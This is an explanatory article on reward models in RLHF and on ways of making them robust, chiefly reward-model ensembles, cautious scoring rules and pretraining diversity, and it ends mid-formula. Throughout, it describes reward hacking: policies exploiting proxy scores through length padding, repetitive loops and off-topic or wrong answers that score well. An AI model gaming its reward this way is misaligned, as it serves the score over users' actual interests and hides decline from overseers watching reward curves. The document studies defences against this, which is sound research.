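# Reward model ensembles, weight averaging and other ways to make reward models robust

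## Reward models, how optimisation exploits them, and what combining them can fix

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use its score as the target when they train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score replaces human judgements, which would be far too slow and expensive to collect for every answer. Because the score is only an estimate, a language model trained hard enough to raise it will end up producing answers that score well but are not good. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Some remedies use several reward models, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistakes. Others change the training labels or correct a single model.

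### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such feedback. Asked who the South African president is, the older model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and didn't have to write an ideal reply or score the difference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores.

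To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable by minimising the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other.

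Suppose the network scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.82. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and the training step changes little. If the label favours the second, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient on the score difference is about four and a half times as large. The larger update is appropriate when the network is wrong, but it also means that wrong labels have the most effect on pairs the network had already ordered correctly.

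Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same probability, because only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter. The data therefore do not fix a zero point, and two reward models trained on the same pairs can put it in different places. This becomes a problem when scores from several models are combined. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that the median or minimum of several scores is meaningless unless the models' scales are aligned, and they add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

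Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has one output. Much of what a reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from pretraining, and reward models built on the same pretrained network start out with a lot in common.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

The language model under optimisation is the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy's parameters alone: sample N answers, score them all, keep the highest. This is best-of-N. It still changes the distribution of answers that a user sees, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment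 policy*, proved that for best-of-N

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

This allows at most 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Distance grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going further soon requires a very large number of them.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula rises without limit. The bound is close to exact for long texts, where any particular answer is very improbable, and most experiments on reward hacking still use it for their horizontal axis.

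Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimal policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). With λ = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by e², about 7.4, whether or not the point is deserved. The penalty limits how far an error in the reward model can move the policy, but it does not identify the error, and it also holds the policy back where the reward model is right. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as a complement to better reward models, not a substitute for them.

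### Where learned reward models are still in use

Much reinforcement learning now runs without a learned reward. A program can compare answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on code. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes such rules as interpretable and less susceptible to reward hacking, and says they take little compute. They work only where a program can check the result. A newer option for open-ended tasks is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the verdicts are combined into a number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

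Training reports for recent open-weight models show how developers divide training between automatic checks and learned reward models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia devoted most of the training to tasks with checkable answers, followed by a stage for software engineering and a separate, later RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers for logic and code, a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that cannot be verified, and a judge with rubrics for research reports. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of learned reward model because each has weaknesses that the others partly cover. Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning, to select training data and to rank candidate answers when a model is in use (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*,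 2025).

Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate replies, analyses the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then gives both a helpfulness score and a ranking. Nvidia's researchers argue in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Which kind performs better seems to depend on size. In the comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output a single number were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from there to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

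Generative reward models still have some of the same problems as earlier ones. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its generative reward model preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and that corrections made before training often failed during reinforcement learning. Its developers therefore monitored length throughout the run and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit it.

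### How the score parts company with quality

Measuring reward hacking requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

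The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β how quickly exploitation reduces it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Somewhat unexpectedly, a larger policy did not overoptimise more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

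One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic (at N = 30,000 an answer about potholes did well on both), and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

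In these experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. They also point out a larger limitation, which is that their set-up treats the gold model as right by definition and so leaves out any gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want.

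In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) kept the design but scaled it up, using a reference model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far one should optimise given the amount of preference data. They derived a formula in a simplified model and then fitted it to the experiments. In this formula, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once the amount of data limits the gain, a larger KL budget brings no further improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data help slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by about 12 per cent.

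*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with generative reward models. The task was creative writing, and the reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. A policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict peaked at a reference Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy trained against a judge of the same size that gives its verdict without reasoning first peaked at 961, even though the reasoning judge was more accurate on a fixed set of test pairs. The same reversal appeared in seven of eight matched settings. The two judges also differed in how they were trained, and a limited check with another reference was inconclusive, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training. It is better evidence that accuracy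 on held-out pairs is a poor predictor of how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

This makes reward hacking hard to notice. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one common form in which the reward stays flat or climbs while KL divergence grows and the text decays into repetitive loops. The reward curve alone looks healthy, and only a separate judge kept out of training shows the decline.

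### Scarce data, noisy labels and misleading features

Reward models go wrong for different reasons, and whether a second model helps depends on the reason.

Scarce data is the most obvious source of error in a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. The shortage is worst for the answers the policy gives after optimisation. The comparisons cover answers from before optimisation, which then moves the policy towards answers unlike them, a change known as distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong, where a program that knew the game's true reward supplied the comparisons in place of people. When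 the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. For answers unlike those in the training data, a reward model's score depends partly on accidents such as its random initialisation and the order of its training examples.

Labels are noisy because people disagree or make mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, and flipped a quarter of their synthetic labels to imitate this disagreement. Christiano and colleagues corrected for noise in training by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

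Random error in a score makes optimisation less efficient, but it does not easily explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case where the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) of a point in true quality, or half a point if the variances are equal. True quality therefore keeps rising as long as the proxy does. In their experiments, the gold labels contained no noise, yet the gold score still eventually fell. Aouad and colleagues likewise find that noisy labels do not change the form of their law.

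Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to features that correlate with quality in the training data but stop doing so as the policy moves away from that data. Length is the standard example. Annotators choose the longer answer more often than not, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to treat length as a sign of quality. That may be a fair guess within the ordinary range of answers, but optimisation pushes the policy outside it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In an experiment reported in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard RLHF on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B doubled its average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant that scales the reward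 down for excess length achieved comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so the added text was mostly padding.

More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this, because they would contain the same correlation, and any network trained on them is likely to learn it.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The idea of using several reward models dates from the start of modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. By default, they fitted three reward predictors, each to its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They then put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Later authors call this a prediction ensemble to distinguish it from weight averaging, which averages the networks' parameters to produce one model.

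Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that all the models share. Suppose a good answer deserves a score of 1 and a bad one deserves 0, but one reward model overrates the bad answer by 3 points. Used alone, that model picks the bad answer. If its scores are averaged with those of four models without this fault, the bad answer gets 0.6 and the good answer scores higher. If all five models overrate the bad answer by 3 points, its average is 3 and it still scores higher than the good one. When errors are partly correlated, adding models reduces the variance of the average error only down to a floor.

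Eisenstein and colleagues show both cases with real answers from a dialogue model. In one, a single reward model gave an off-topic reply a positive score, which the other members' scores could outweigh. In the other, every member of the ensemble favourably scored a long-winded reply that never addressed the request.

Averaging can reduce the errors that scarce data tend to produce, because networks with different random seeds generalise differently where data are missing. It helps less with noisy labels. If every model trains on the same mislabelled pairs, the models share some of the resulting errors, and resampling the data, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes those errors only partly independent. A bias towards longer responses is close to the worst case for averaging, because every model learns it from the same human choices.

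An ensemble provides a measure of how far its members disagree as well as an average score. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which clips to show to people, because they expected human labels to be most useful where the predictors disagreed. They called the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Disagreement can also be built into the reward itself. Optimisation can exploit a plain average because one model's large error can outweigh the correct scores of the others. In the example above, if the faulty model overrates the bad answer by 6 points instead of 3, the average comes to 1.2 and the bad answer wins again, although the other four models scored it correctly. A rule that took the lowest of the five scores would have rejected it.

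## Cautious scoring with several reward models: Coste et al., 2023

In 2023, Coste and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared three ways to combine scores from several reward models. One is cautious and takes the lowest score, one takes a plain average, and one penalises disagreement between the models. They describe their work as the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a large reference reward model in place of human judges.

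### Three ways to combine the scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give to the same answer. The three rules are

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum, or worst-case optimisation: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty, or uncertainty-weighted optimisation: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The number λ sets how much disagreement lowers the combined score, and developers choose it separately from the weight on the KL penalty.

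Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 0.2, 1.0 | 2.50 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because B's three high scores outweigh its two low ones, while the minimum and the variance penalty both rank A higher. Choosing A avoids a mistake if B contains some trick that wrongly earns high scores from three of the models, but it rejects an excellent answer if the other two models scored B too low. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

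If all five models wrongly give a bad answer, C, a score of 3.0, it wins under every rule. Its minimum equals its mean and its variance is zero, so neither taking the minimum nor penalizing variance lowers its score, however large λ is.

For A and B, the size of λ does matter. The variance penalty ranks A higher only when λ is above about 0.2. At 0.1, it ranks B higher, as the mean does. It also penalizes high and low outliers alike. If four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 6, the penalty brings the result down to 1.52, below the score the four agree on, while the minimum is still 2. But if the fifth model's score is −2, the minimum is −2, however high the other four scores are. One model that underrates good answers can therefore make the minimum much too low.

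If the reward models' scores have different zero points, taking the minimum can amount to using only the model with the lowest scores. The mean doesn't have this problem, because a constant offset in one model's scores shifts the mean by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, so the ranking doesn't change.

The three rules turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who may reweight the five scores to make an answer look as bad as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The best the adversary can do is

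R = −β · log( (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k ).

When β is very large, the penalty for reweighting keeps the adversary from changing the weights much, and R approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and R becomes the minimum. For values of β in between, if the scores follow a normal distribution, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

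Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the approximation gets worse as λ grows. For answer B with λ = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.38 and the variance penalty gives 1.25. With λ = 1, the full formula gives 0.91, but the variance penalty gives a score of almost zero. This is below the lowest of the five models' scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it. Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance reliably. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71 per cent.

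### The experiment

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models, as the policy. They built the reward models from other Pythia models by replacing the output layer, which left networks of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The reference was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. AlpacaFarm's developers had trained this model on human preferences.

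The researchers first trained the policy and the reward models to follow instructions, using 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the researchers used the reference model's scores to label one answer as preferred. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25 per cent of these labels at random. The reward models trained on this data predicted held-out labels correctly 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

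Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Coste and colleagues did not resample the comparisons for each model, because training on less data makes each model worse.

Coste et al. tested best-of-N up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. Smaller values of N required no further generation or scoring, because the same answers could be reused. For each prompt, they can be ranked by proxy score to calculate the probability that each would rank first in a random draw of N. The expected reference score is the average of the answers' reference scores, weighted by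 these probabilities.

For reinforcement learning, Coste et al. used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small updates, and ran it for 3,000 steps. As a baseline, they optimised against each of the five ensemble members alone and averaged the results.

### Results for best-of-N

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 70 per cent in best-of-N. In the detailed results, for reward models of 44 million parameters, gains over the single-model baseline reach about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

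A percentage gain in a reward score is hard to interpret because the score has no fixed zero, so the table shows win rates. Each is the share of prompts for which the answer obtained with the ensemble got a higher reference score than the answer obtained with a single reward model. A quarter of the labels were wrong, and λ was 0.5.

| Method and reward model size | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
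|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75 per cent gain at 44 million parameters corresponds to winning about 58 times in 100. In best-of-N sampling, most of the advantage comes from using five reward models instead of one. The choice of rule for combining their scores adds little, and at 1.3 billion parameters the mean does slightly better than the minimum.

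The rules differ more clearly in how the reference score changes as N grows. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter models, the reference score under the mean rose and then fell, so the mean still overoptimised. Under the minimum and the variance penalty, the score did not fall up to N = 12,500. With clean labels, none of the three rules overoptimised, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe without added noise within their sampling budget, which was smaller than the N = 60,000 that Gao and colleagues had reached.

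The ensembles gained more when labels were noisy, even though all five members trained on the same wrong labels. The members' scores disagreed far more after training on noisy labels than on clean ones. The wrong labels seem to have caused different errors in each member, depending on the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer, and averaging can remove errors that differ between members.

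Some of the single reward models also led to overoptimisation while others didn't, and their loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which would. The model with the highest held-out loss was among those that avoided it, while some with lower losses did not. This strengthens the case for an ensemble, because a developer who trained one reward model, or trained five and kept the one with the best validation result, could easily have ended up with a bad one.

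### Reinforcement learning needs a small KL penalty as well

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation and ended with higher reference scores than the mean or a single model, but they did not fully prevent the decline. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered its final score.

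By the formula for the optimal policy, one undeserved point of reward can multiply an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 150, at a penalty weight of 0.2, and by e¹⁰⁰ at 0.01. In the long run, the smaller penalty would hardly restrain a policy that had found a large error, so the ensemble must have provided most of the protection against such errors. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, with the same small penalty and noisy labels, the ensembles' reference scores stayed close to their best level. Coste and colleagues conclude that developers would no longer need to stop training early, although they tested the longer run only with 44-million-parameter reward models.

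The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. With the smallest reward models, the policy trained on the mean won only 50.8 per cent of comparisons against policies trained on single models, while the policy trained with the variance penalty won 59 per cent. This is probably partly because best-of-N can only choose among answers that the original policy produces, while reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common if a single reward model in the ensemble overrates it.

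The members' disagreement during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20 per cent when it was trained with the variance penalty at λ = 0.1. The smaller increase is weak evidence on its own because the penalty directly rewards low variance, but the reference score, which was not used in training, was also higher with the penalty.

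In the sample answers, the cautious rules prevented repetition but not factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Policies trained with the cautious rules wrote normal-looking paragraphs, which Coste and colleagues count as strong results, but the paragraphs were full of mistakes. One placed the airport 43 miles from the city and another about 70 miles to the east, when it is roughly 14 miles south. Five reward models of 44 million parameters can disagree about endless repetition, but probably none of them can detect that the airport's location is wrong.

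Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well, so it needed little tuning, and taking the minimum has no such parameter. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little. Larger reward models and more training data also helped, and ensembles kept their advantage as either increased.

Hahami and colleagues prefer to calculate λ rather than tune it. Their default is 1/(2β), where β is now the weight on the KL penalty. If that weight is 0.01, λ is 50, far above the 0.1 and 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used, and an answer like B would score about −122. Hahami and colleagues allow for a different ratio between the two weights, and they suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for variances that poorly measure the real uncertainty. Their work is theoretical and does not test the default, so the tuned values are the safer guide for now.

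Scoring an answer with five reward models takes five times as much computing as scoring it with one. Training them takes comparatively little computing, because all five start from the same pretrained network, whereas a larger reward model would need a larger pretrained network. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ways to reduce the extra computing, such as giving one shared network several output layers.

### Caution without disagreement

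All three rules fail on answer C because they detect a problem only when the members disagree. Another warning sign is an answer that looks unlike those the reward model normally scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a penalty for such answers that needs only one reward model.

They trained a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's activations at one layer, using ordinary answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate on familiar answers and tend to be poor on strange ones. The final score is the reward minus λ times the squared prediction error. Robotics and game-playing researchers had long used prediction error for the opposite purpose, adding it to an agent's reward so that the agent would explore.

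Yu and colleagues tested the method in best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The problems had known solutions, so they measured quality as the share of correct answers and used no reference reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at N = 512. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

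The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, are more ambiguous. The accuracy of the answers chosen using the reward model fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Adding the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0 per cent, but choosing the most familiar-looking answer without the reward model gave 22.1 per cent. The penalty helped mainly by counteracting a reward model that was useless for these tasks. Formatting may also explain part of the gain, since the familiar answers were usually the ones that followed the required format.

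A novelty penalty could catch answer C if C is unusual, but it would not catch a bad answer of a familiar type that the reward model has always overrated. It can also penalise a good answer for being original.

### What the design left untested

Coste and colleagues took their labels from a model. The 25 per cent rate of flipped labels matches how often human annotators disagree, but the flips were random. The noise therefore has no pattern like the human preference for long answers, which makes it unusually easy for an ensemble to average away. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference model is also right by definition, so exploiting a bias that it shares with the reward models counts as an improvement.

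The reward models also stayed fixed while the policy changed. In practice, developers often collect new comparisons and retrain, and Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help then. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same reference model and four rounds of retraining. They combined the reward models from successive rounds. With reward models built on a 70-million-parameter network, the mean was not significantly better than the newest model alone. With a 160-million-parameter network, both the mean and the minimum improved markedly, and by the fourth round they came close to a single model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

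With fresh labels available, a single reward model trained on all the pooled data worked at least as well as the ensemble, and it takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning. This comparison does not exactly repeat the original test, because the ensemble members were trained on answers from different policies and so differed by more than seed.

A more basic limitation is that the members share their pretraining, so all five lack anything their common network fails to represent. In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had already trained ensembles of language reward models and used the members' disagreement to decide which comparisons to label. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this did no better than choosing at random. Disagreement was only weakly related to actual error, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to the members' common base model.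 Coste and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, so we cannot tell from their results how many errors like answer C are caused by shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues, who did vary it and used human preference labels, came to less favourable conclusions about what ensembles can prevent.

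## Ensembles with different pretraining: Eisenstein et al., 2023

The suspicion that sharing a pretrained network makes reward models too alike goes back to Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They found that labelling the pairs on which an ensemble's members disagreed was no better than labelling random pairs. They then investigated whether the selection rule was at fault or the members' disagreement predicted their errors poorly.

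Eisenstein et al. trained one reward model on all the human comparisons they had and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn at random from those probabilities. This let them measure each ensemble's error on every pair and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and never more than 0.36, even with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 per cent of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that responses given a 70 per cent chance of being preferred were preferred about 70 per cent of the time. These predictions captured how noisy the labels were, but gave little indication of where the ensemble was wrong.

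Each member of Gleave and Irving's ensemble had a new output layer and its own random half of the comparisons. Resampling the comparisons made no significant difference. The members all started from the same pretrained network, and Gleave and Irving thought fine-tuning itself kept them similar, because it needs little data only when the network stays close to its pretrained state. They suggested pretraining several language models but did not try it, and their evidence came from one task, judging summaries.

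### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text. No run got through the whole collection, so each network learned from partly different text. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

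They used these to compare two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a finetune ensemble come from the same pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first two, summarising Reddit posts and holding a dialogue as an assistant, the reward models learned from human preference labels. In the third, the policy summarised news articles and the reward model judged only whether the article supported the summary. This reward model learned from individually labelled examples rather than comparisons.

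Two larger models judged the results. One was the largest T5, which was more accurate than any of the reward models but could share their errors because it was fine-tuned on the same preference data. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that was not trained on that data. They showed it two answers in both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority. No people rated the final answers, so the results depend on how accurate these two models are.

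### Equal on the test set, different on the policy's answers

The 25 models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, so a developer would have no reason to prefer one to another on that basis. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

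D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had called this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data, just as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. These models can behave very differently on unfamiliar data.

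Their study included an experiment much like Eisenstein and colleagues' (the two papers share several authors). They took five pretraining runs of BERT, an earlier Google language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on one standard test set. Their scores varied much more on tests designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. On many of these tests, models from the same pretraining run performed similarly.

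D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour, so that every model trained on them should show the same defect. An ensemble can help only with underspecification.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested their reward models for underspecification by using one of them to choose the best of 64 summaries and scoring that summary with the others. At 3 billion parameters, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The chosen summaries averaged 2.88 under the reward model that chose them, 2.63 under other models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 under models from different runs. Scores from the same run therefore showed 89 per cent of the apparent improvement, and scores from different runs only 76 per cent.

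A second reward model built on the same network is therefore too weak a check on the first. Eisenstein and colleagues point to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimised a policy against one and evaluated the policy with the other. Both models started from networks pretrained on the same data, so the experiment may have understated reward hacking.

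The choice of summary also depended on pretraining. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for two from different runs and less than 2 per cent by chance. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different runs.

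### Giving every member the same zero point

The members' scores had to be corrected before they could be combined, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine each model's zero point. The zero point can vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each model's overall average would not align the scores.

Suppose three reward models score two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A, centred | B, centred |
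|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Model 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Two of the three models rank B higher, but the median raw score is higher for A. Model 1 has the middle zero point, so the median equals its score for both A and B. A penalty on the spread of the scores would also be misleading, because most of the spread comes from the different zero points. Centring each model's two scores on zero makes the median higher for B, which matches the majority.

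Eisenstein and colleagues built the centring into training by adding a second term to the loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)², with η = 0.01,

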